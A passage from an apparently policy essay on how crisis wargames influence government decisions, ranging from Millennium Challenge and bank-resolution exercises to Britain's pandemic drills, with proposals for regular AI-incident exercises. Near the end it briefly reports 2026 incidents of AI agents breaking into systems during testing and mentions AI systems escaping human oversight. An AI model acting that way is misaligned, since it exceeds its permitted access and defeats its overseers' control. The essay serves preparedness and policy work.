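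The December 2002 decision to vaccinate soldiers and health workers is even harder to credit to Dark Winter. By then the government was preparing to invade Iraq and suspected that Iraq might have the virus. Any influence the exercise had was not clearly for the better, given the doubts about the transmission rate it assumed.

The follow-up to Hurricane Pam failed. Later workshops were delayed, partly for lack of money, and planners were still working on parts of the response when Katrina arrived 13 months after the exercise. In War Room, Ed McGrady blames a wider pattern in which exercises produce skilled emergency professionals, who are then confused and frustrated when politicians take over in a real disaster. After the anthrax attacks, he and others designed games to improve communication between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its parent health department, but the same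 problems came back with Covid-19.

McGrady recommends involving senior leaders, but the transition exercise shows that this isn't enough. On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration, the incoming heads of major departments and the officials they would replace discussed several emergencies, including a pandemic. The incoming heads would soon have the authority to act, but they had no pandemic decision to make and much else to learn that week, and most of them had left the government by the time Covid-19 arrived three years later. When a minister leaves, the government loses what the minister learned unless someone has written it down and given it to a permanent official.

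The lessons of Crimson Contagion, by contrast, were fresh, but the government had little time to use them. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. The health department's draft report was ready in October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. No government could have built mask factories in that time, but the administration could have settled who was in charge, which costs almost nothing. Instead, it moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020, in the middle of the emergency.

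The vaccine order that Trump signed in September 2019 is the most plausible result of Crimson Contagion. It came a month after the final session and dealt with the same disease. But officials had wanted faster ways of making influenza vaccine for years, and the order did not resolve the confusion over leadership. To show that the exercise influenced the order, we would need evidence that a draft changed after August.

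### How bosses, players and sponsors bend results

The SIGMA players reached a sound result that their superiors set aside, but a leader can also receive a bad result because someone with an interest in the answer has interfered with the game. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) identifies three groups who do this: the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game. He draws mainly on his own experience at the US Naval War College and does not name the games, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

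In one major game, a superior and a member of the sponsor's staff overruled the director and changed the design halfway through. The change destroyed information the sponsor needed, and analysts could no longer compare play before and after it. An outsider can check for this by asking whether the rules, the scenario or the teams changed during play. Downes-Martin wants the report to record every such change, who ordered it and its likely effects. If players remember a change that the report leaves out, the conclusions deserve little trust.

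Senior players may redesign a game because they are used to being in charge. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer do this while leading a team, which seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored the game. In an AI game, a former minister might call cyberattacks a distraction and tell the facilitator to drop them. The sign of this would be a plan that doesn't address the problem it was supposed to solve. Junior players are the best people to ask whether this happened, preferably in private. To prevent it, Downes-Martin recommends explaining the design to senior players beforehand, using any good ideas they have, and replacing those who won't play by the rules.

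Sponsors can cause trouble before the game begins, because some already know what answer they want and others have not worked out what they are asking. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin the main objective of a game, but he refused to start work until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them. Downes-Martin now recommends interviewing the sponsor for about an hour, focusing on four questions: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it already, and when do you leave this job? The director then writes one to three pages of objectives for the sponsor to sign.

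The third question is especially useful for AI policy. Suppose a technology minister asks for a game about licensing powerful models. If someone asks why there is no licensing law already, the minister may reveal that the finance ministry has blocked it twice. The game then needs someone to play the finance minister, and the results need to reach the actual finance minister. The fourth question would have exposed the weakness of the 2017 transition exercise on the outgoing American side. It also shows the limits of any follow-up that depends on one person's support.

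An outsider who wants to know whether a sponsor distorted a game should ask for the signed objectives and check whether they are dated before play, because objectives written afterward may just describe the game's results.

### Games held to confirm a view

Brynen warns that bad games can do real damage. Gamewashing, for example, makes a plan harder to criticise because it has "passed" a game. The timing often reveals gamewashing. If a government announces a policy in March and holds a game about it in April, the game is unlikely to change the policy, though it may still improve how officials carry it out.

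The question organisers set is also a sign of whether they are testing a plan. In War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, recommends open-ended questions over asking whether a concept works, yes or no. Players can more easily criticise a plan for AI incidents when asked what would make it fail than when asked whether it works. Before play, an outsider could also ask the sponsor which result would make them drop the plan, since a sponsor who can't think of one isn't testing it.

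Results can still be distorted after the game ends. Nagle notes that hierarchical organisations tend to lose information by agreeing on a single recommendation before they report to the person in charge. He proposes that the people running the game record the players' unresolved disagreements, and that advisers then argue them out in front of the decision-maker. If a report on a contentious subject such as open-weight models contains no dissent, some has probably been left out.

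### The dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous accusation of rigging concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise that combined live forces with simulation. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, commanding the weaker enemy side, quickly sank 19 American ships and put the carrier battle group out of action. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do. Van Riper gave up his command and complained that a free contest had become scripted to produce an American victory.

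The organisers had a practical reason for restarting, since thousands of troops had assembled for live training that would have been wasted if the exercise had ended after a few days. A restart is not dishonest in itself. If a team learns that its fleet can be sunk in an opening attack, it makes sense to record the loss, put the ships back and see what else can go wrong. The dispute is about what the later phase could prove. Once the organisers had limited the enemy, an American victory was little evidence that the new methods would beat an enemy without those limits.

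One sign of this distortion is a report that omits the early defeat, or mentions it but draws its conclusions from the final result. Another is a restriction on only one side that the scenario does not explain. In a game about AI, a facilitator might rule that a stolen model can't be copied because copying would end the game too soon. Players could still learn about diplomacy from the rest of the session, but the session would not be evidence that a government can recover a stolen model.

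Van Riper's complaint was more informative than LeMay's about SIGMA because he named particular decisions that others could check. LeMay's broader objection was about the power of bombing, and the Pentagon could have examined it by running the game again with heavier attacks. When a losing player says a game was rigged, it helps to ask which ruling was wrong and what would have happened under a different one.

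Millennium Challenge also had an effect that people often overlook because of the dispute. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side, drew tactical lessons from the defeat. Nagle writes that Bell later set up more than 20 red teams in the organisations he led. These groups attack an organisation's own plans to find weaknesses. Bell had experienced the defeat himself, and he could create the teams on his own authority. Nagle doesn't rule out that Bell would have set them up anyway, and red teams were becoming more popular in those years. Still, the link between the experience and the action is more direct than in most of these cases.

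### A test for games about AI

Someone outside government can judge whether an AI game influenced policy by asking four questions.

1. **What was pending?** The organiser should be able to name a bill, budget, licence or plan that was still open on the day of play. "AI policy" is too vague. If officials had already agreed on the answer, as they largely had before the second SIGMA game, the most to expect is a change in how they carry it out.
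2. **Who heard the result?** The answer should be a name or a post, with a date. A report sent to "policymakers" may have reached nobody who could act. It also helps to know whether the decision-maker heard the unwelcome parts and any dissent.
3. **What changed?** Compare the documents from before and after the game. A new clause, budget line or instruction counts, but a speech praising the exercise does not. Then look for another cause, such as an attack, an election or a proposal that officials had already drafted.
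4. **By when?** The organiser should set the date before play and name the person who has to meet it. A list of emergency contacts should take weeks. A change in the law may take a year or more.

Suppose a government plays a game in January 2027 in which a company's AI agents break into hospitals. The players discover that the company can wait a week before telling anyone. A bill on AI incidents is due in parliament in April, and its December draft sets no reporting deadline. The technology minister attends the debriefing and asks a named official for an amendment by 1 March. The April version requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours.

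That would be good evidence, but an outsider should still check whether hospitals had been lobbying for the same amendment, or whether there was a real break-in in February. The case becomes much stronger if the official sent an email the day after the game explaining why the clause is needed. If the December draft already had a blank marked "reporting deadline", only the number 24 may have come from the game.

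The US Army could settle much of the doubt about whether its September 2025 exercise led to Project ARIA by publishing its plans from August 2025. The July 2026 congressional wargame is difficult to link to a decision because the committees have not named a bill or budget decision that it was supposed to inform.

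## Making exercises a standing duty

Most people who have played AI games have done so only once. When a minister who has played leaves office, the government loses that experience, as happened after the 2017 American transition exercise. Repeated exercises reach current officeholders and let organisers check whether anyone has fixed the problems found last time. Few governments besides Estonia's are known to hold repeated exercises for their top officials, and the clearest exception is in banking.

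### Rehearsing the failure of a global bank

A global systemically important bank is so large and so closely tied to other banks that its failure could damage the world economy. If one fails, the authorities try to put it through resolution, a legal process that keeps its vital services running while shareholders and creditors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses.

Suppose an American bank with a large London subsidiary fails on a Friday night. The American authorities want to keep the whole group running until Monday. The British authorities want to protect customers in London, and could stop the subsidiary's cash from leaving the country. If each side expects the other to hold on to whatever it can, both have reason to act first, and the joint plan fails. So the people in charge need some confidence in one another beforehand.

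On 13 October 2014, the heads of the American and British treasuries and financial regulators took part in an exercise on such a failure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that insures deposits and deals with failed banks, hosted it. UK Government's *U.S. and U.K. officials meet to discuss key components for the resolution* lists the participants, including Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, Federal Reserve chair Janet Yellen, Chancellor George Osborne and Bank of England governor Mark Carney. Lew and Osborne were cabinet members, so the exercise included national leaders as well as regulators. Staff from the two countries had worked together since late 2012, publishing a joint paper and running detailed simulations, before asking their superiors to spend time on the subject.

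The second exercise, on 10 October 2016, added the European Banking Union, the group of EU countries that share a bank supervisor and a resolution authority. That authority, the Single Resolution Board, gained its full powers that year. Planning for the exercise had begun in late 2015 and included a staff exercise, according to the board's *U.S., European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning*.

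Organisers now call the event the Trilateral Principal Level Exercise. They held or scheduled further exercises in April 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The FDIC's notice (2026) for the latest exercise, on 18 April 2026, lists finance ministries, central banks, resolution authorities and market regulators.

It is unclear how often the principals have met. The FDIC's *U.S., European Banking Union, and UK Officials Meet for Planned Coordination Exercise* (2019) counted two earlier exercises, but the Single Resolution Board (2022) counted six earlier "principal level events". Either the principals met three more times in the three years after April 2019, or the later figure includes meetings that were not full exercises.

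We also can't be sure who attended after 2014. The 2022 notice listed the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve as expected participants. The 2026 notice mentioned only "principals and senior officials" from each body. The Single Resolution Board (2026) confirmed that its chair, Dominique Laboureix, was taking part, but we don't know whether the American Treasury secretary did.

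The organisers described the 2016 event as a discussion exercise, and the account of 2014 also describes a high-level discussion, so these may have been structured discussions rather than strategic games. No American, British or eurozone bank of this size has gone through resolution since 2014, so no real failure has tested what the principals learned. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities, who are not part of the trilateral series, arranged its sale to UBS instead of putting it through resolution. The series is therefore good evidence that principals will keep making time for an exercise, but not that the exercise would help them handle a crisis better.

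### Why the principals keep coming back

The announcements mention no law requiring anyone to attend, so the exercise seems to continue out of habit and mutual interest. Nobody appears to have studied why it has lasted, but the circumstances suggest several reasons.

The principals can rehearse using powers they actually have. The Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills* (2014) explains that American law requires large financial firms to give the Federal Reserve and the FDIC "credible" plans for their own orderly failure. Britain and the Banking Union have their own resolution laws. A British official can therefore ask an American one what the FDIC would do on Sunday evening and expect an answer based on a statute and a particular bank's plan.

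They also know whom they would have to call. The list of institutions has changed little since 2016, and some of the people have stayed too. Yellen took part in 2014 as head of the Federal Reserve and was Treasury secretary during the 2022 exercise. Andrew Bailey, who also played in 2014, became governor of the Bank of England in 2020. In December 2017, between the second and third exercises, American and EU regulators signed an arrangement on sharing information and cooperating in a resolution, Regulatory Report noted. The exercises may have helped them reach the arrangement, but regulators had plenty of other reasons to want one.

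Attending takes little of their time. All six exercises with known dates were planned to coincide with the meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, which bring finance ministers and central bank governors together twice a year. The first two fell on Columbus Day, an American public holiday, and the other four on Saturdays. Officials who are already in Washington have less reason to decline an exercise held on a day when offices are closed.

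The players also have little to fear from the press, because the public gets only a few paragraphs on the purpose of the exercise and the institutions taking part, without the scenario, the decisions or a list of weaknesses. This also prevents markets from guessing which bank the regulators are worried about. But parliaments and voters can't tell whether the principals have solved any of the problems they discuss.

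Finally, the first players remembered the 2008 financial crisis. The British announcement in 2014 presented the exercise as part of post-crisis work on handling failing banks without cost to taxpayers. Memories of the crisis alone probably can't explain why the series continued into 2026, when few of the original players still held their posts. By then the FDIC had an established format and a regular place in the calendar.

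The regular schedule is the easiest part to copy, but it can't be enough on its own, because finance ministers meet in Washington every spring without rehearsing most of the subjects on their agenda. The principals would still have a reason to attend after a change of government, because they need each other's cooperation to use their own powers successfully.

### Britain's pandemic exercises

Britain's experience with pandemics shows what can happen without a regular series of exercises. After Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise held in 2016, the country went nearly a decade before holding another of its kind. Covid-19 struck in between, and in July 2024 the public inquiry's first report concluded that the UK had not learned enough from past exercises and outbreaks. The government moved so slowly that its 2011 influenza strategy stayed in place until March 2026.

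Two of the inquiry's recommendations deal with exercises. The sixth asks the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. The exercise should cover every stage of a pandemic, from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The seventh, listed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), concerns publishing the findings and lessons of civil emergency exercises. If a government follows both, the public can compare the findings of successive exercises.

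Exercise Pegasus was the first result. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so officials could not simply reuse their plans for influenza or Covid-19. Every government department took part.

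Ministers also took part in Pegasus. *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a paper for the board of NHS England (Marsh, 2025), defines a "Tier 1" exercise such as Pegasus as one in which ministers participate and COBR, the government's crisis meeting, is activated. Baroness Anderson, a government whip, answered questions on Pegasus in the House of Lords in January 2026, but she did not name the ministers or describe their decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2026). We therefore know less about their part in it than about Jeremy Hunt's in Cygnus.

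Each phase involved about 6,000 professionals, and the organisers also consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups. But the exercise required little of hospitals. Marsh's paper proposed that local emergency planners complete a workbook and that the health service avoid placing further demands on hospitals and other providers. Pegasus therefore tested coordination between organisations much more than how a crowded ward would cope.

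Members of the Lords found other weaknesses. Lord Scriven said that local planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to retain the staff trained during Pegasus. Baroness Finn pointed out that a real pandemic is relentless, while the players had weeks to recover between phases. Anderson replied that the exercise aimed partly to make sure that the right people were in place and knew each other, which had not always been the case during Covid-19. Three separate days can achieve that, but they are a poor test of whether a minister makes good decisions after a month without a day off.

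### What has changed since Pegasus

The UK Government's new *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, draws on early findings from Pegasus and commits the government to publishing a full report on the exercise in winter 2026. No final report appears to have come out by early December. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for the summer, which may explain some of the wait, but the last of the three main days was more than a year ago.

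The strategy comes with around £1 billion for health protection. According to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, it includes larger stockpiles of equipment, a system for testing the whole population and a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill, which would give ministers legal options prepared in advance.

Not all of this came from Pegasus. Before the exercise began, the government had already promised a new strategy in its response to the inquiry, and most of the measures address problems that were obvious during Covid-19. But Pegasus was much better timed than SIGMA, because officials were still drafting the strategy when they received the interim findings. Readers will be able to distinguish the lessons of Pegasus from those the government had already learned from the pandemic only if the final report states which parts of the draft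 changed.

Ministers have also promised to make such exercises routine. In *Emergencies*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2025) describes a National Exercise Programme with a Tier 1 exercise every year, with departments taking part at ministerial level. Anderson told the Lords that the government had guaranteed one major exercise a year and would publish the findings. The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack* (2026) reports that ministers and hundreds of officials are due to take part in Britain's biggest home defence exercise in decades in 2027, which will cover cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage.

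Ministers can drop a promise more easily than a law. In November 2026, a Lords committee called for routine stress tests to become a statutory requirement for public and private organisations (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). It also wanted a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service rank (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The government already plans to review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the law on emergency planning, and could use that review to write the annual exercise into law.

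### Finance ministries turn to AI

The first plans for regular AI exercises by governments also come from finance. On 18 May 2026, the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies simulated a simultaneous cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The previous exercise was in 2024, and the group has adopted a long-term strategy to hold them more often and more consistently. The group named the institutions involved but did not say that ministers or central bank governors played, and the simulated attack did not specifically involve AI.

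In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, who were in Bangkok for the IMF's annual meeting, approved tabletop exercises on "frontier AI", the most advanced models. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that G7 deputies had already discussed the idea. A Japanese official added that governments would use the results to revise their manuals and that private banks might join some exercises, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*.

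The scenarios may include criminals using AI to strengthen a cyberattack and an attack on the infrastructure that AI depends on, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised a *Financial Times* report. LB.ua also relayed an IMF warning that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software weakness before it became public or on the same day, compared with about 20% in 2018. A good exercise would therefore make regulators decide within hours whether to disconnect a bank or leave it running while attackers may still be inside. An exercise in which regulators wait several days for banks to install a fix would be out of date.

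This plan has a good chance of surviving because it adds a new subject to an existing practice. The ministries know each other, have manuals they can revise, and meet several times a year. But the ministers have approved the exercises without publicly promising to play in them. If only deputies and staff play, the G7 will hold regular AI exercises without training the people who would make the biggest decisions.

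The subject is also narrow. A finance ministry can rehearse its response to an attack on a bank without taking a position on whether an AI company should have released the model used in the attack. This makes agreement easier, but it leaves the hardest part of AI policy for others to decide.

### British preparations for AI incidents

Britain has gone further towards preparing for AI systems that act on their own. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, made a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), announcing £115 million for two programmes. One is on AI and biological threats, and the other is to build a government team or capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. One of the summer's incidents was at the government's own AI Security Institute, which stopped the relevant work and investigated.

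Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. This is another reason for scenario writers to work from what happened, for example by starting with a competent organisation that has left a test system connected to the internet.

On 12 October, the government said it was working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. It would also consider how to identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that Narayan, by then in the cabinet, had warned the same day that a breach of Britain's defences was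 "likely, if not inevitable".

Neither announcement mentions an exercise for ministers, but the annual programme would be an obvious place for one. To test its new response team before a real incident occurs, the government could make an AI incident the subject of the Tier 1 exercise for 2028, or add one to the home defence exercise already planned for 2027.

Critics doubt that the government could do much in such a crisis. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene. A year later, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that the October announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards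 in the face of advanced AI*. The government said, though, that it would explore using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that escape human oversight. An exercise held while that bill is still in parliament could show ministers which powers they would lack.

### Which conditions AI lacks

The table compares AI with the two established subjects. The entries are judgements based on the British, American and European cases above.

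| Condition | Failure of a global bank | Pandemic | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers to rehearse | Strong in all three jurisdictions | Substantial; Britain plans a new bill | Weak or untested |
| Known counterparts | Much the same institutions since 2016 | Health ministries, agencies and local planners | Clear for attacks on banks, unclear for most other incidents |
| A suitable meeting | IMF and World Bank meetings | A national exercise programme in Britain | G7 finance meetings; perhaps the G20 in 2027 |
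| Low publicity | Yes | No; Britain has promised to publish findings | Not yet settled |
| Memory of a disaster | 2008 | Covid-19 | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026, mostly during tests |

The lack of powers is the most serious difference. A British minister in a banking exercise can rehearse a decision that the law already allows, but in a game about a dangerous AI model, the same minister may soon find that the law allows no such decision. Learning this once is valuable, especially while a bill is under consideration, but a minister has little reason to return two years later to learn it again. Regular AI exercises would therefore work best if they started with subjects on which governments can already act, such as attacks on banks and hospitals, and added decisions about the models themselves as new laws made those decisions possible.

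Choosing whom to invite is also harder. In Britain alone, the AI minister, the security minister and the cyber minister share responsibility for using AI to defend government systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If an American company's agents broke into a British hospital, the ministers would need help from the company and probably from Washington. But until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models. An exercise would give each government a chance to learn beforehand what the other would share, though a government that refuses to share a model for testing may also refuse to reveal its plans.

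A meeting is easier to find, because Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and AI will be a central focus, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The United States and China are both members, so a G20 exercise could include the two governments that matter most for advanced AI. But starting with the whole G20 would make the event larger and probably lead to more prepared speeches. The banking series began with two allied countries and nearly two years of staff work before it admitted a third party. British and American officials could follow that order by running a staff exercise first, then a two-hour session for their ministers beside a G20 meeting, and inviting others once the format works.

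Organisers can choose what to make public. AI resembles banking in that attackers could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses, and pandemics in that voters have a legitimate interest in whether ministers can control a dangerous model. For technical weaknesses, governments could follow Gus O'Donnell's rule of fixing first and publishing afterwards. They could disclose missing powers and unclear responsibilities at once, because a hacker gains little from learning, for example, that two ministries disagree about which is in charge.

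Policymakers have a weaker memory of disaster in AI than in banking or public health. The 2026 incidents alarmed Britain enough to bring funding and a cabinet minister's attention, which may be sufficient to start a series of exercises. It is less certain that ministers would still attend after three years without an incident. The banking exercises have continued through longer gaps between crises, but they have powers, counterparts and a regular schedule to support them.

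AI exercises also need to be more frequent than the banking ones. Two or three years between sessions is reasonable for bank failures because the law and the institutions change slowly. An AI scenario from two years ago would describe much weaker systems than today's. Staff could play every few months with updated assumptions, and principals once a year.

### Whether compulsory exercises become box-ticking

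One objection to a legal duty is that ministers would meet it without learning anything. They could attend only to be photographed, read out what their officials had written and leave before the debriefing. Organisers required to run an exercise every year might reuse the same easy scenario. After failing in a real crisis, a government could point out that it had held every required exercise.

Compulsory planning for bank failures partly supports this worry. In a speech, Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said the agency had dropped parts of the plans it required from insured banks because they "simply were not of high value" for dealing with a failure, or were available elsewhere. It had also stopped requiring some speculative material. However, these were written plans rather than exercises, and the agency kept the duty to plan while cutting the paperwork. A regulator that reviews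 its own requirements can correct some box-ticking without abolishing them.

Voluntary exercises are not obviously better. Britain was free to repeat Cygnus but did not hold a comparable exercise for nearly ten years. The banking principals have done well without a known legal duty, but they have strong reasons to attend that most ministers lack. A duty is most useful where those reasons are weak, but players there are also most likely to take part without taking the exercise seriously.

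The best protection is to begin each exercise with what the last one left unfinished. The G7's May 2026 exercise did some of this by testing improvements from previous simulations. In a British AI exercise, the facilitator could start by asking the responsible minister to use a power or call a contact that the previous year's report had found missing. If either is still missing, everyone in the room will notice, even if the minister speaks well.

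Someone outside the responsible department also has to check the results. The UK Government already advises that exercises need a system for learning from them. The prime minister set up a single ministerial committee on resilience in July 2024 (UK Government, 2025), and it could keep the list of unfinished actions. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, describes a separate programme in which independent experts examine plans for the most serious national risks. These experts could also review the scenario, since officials who write their own test will be tempted to avoid questions they can't answer.

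Keeping the scenario secret would also make it harder for participants to rehearse their responses. The British government intends to do this for its 2027 home defence exercise, although staff may still guess a good deal from the announced subject. Organisers could go further by changing one important fact halfway through, such as where the AI company is based, and asking ministers to respond before their officials write a new brief.

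The wording of a duty matters too. The American law on nuclear exercises names the officials who must attend, which addresses only attendance. A duty for AI could require the cabinet to hold one exercise a year, have an independent reviewer write to parliament within three months, and make a named minister answer for each uncorrected problem. The reviewer's letter could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. A minister could still attend without taking the exercise seriously, but parliament would have a record of any problem that recurred from year to year and the name of the minister responsible for fixing it.
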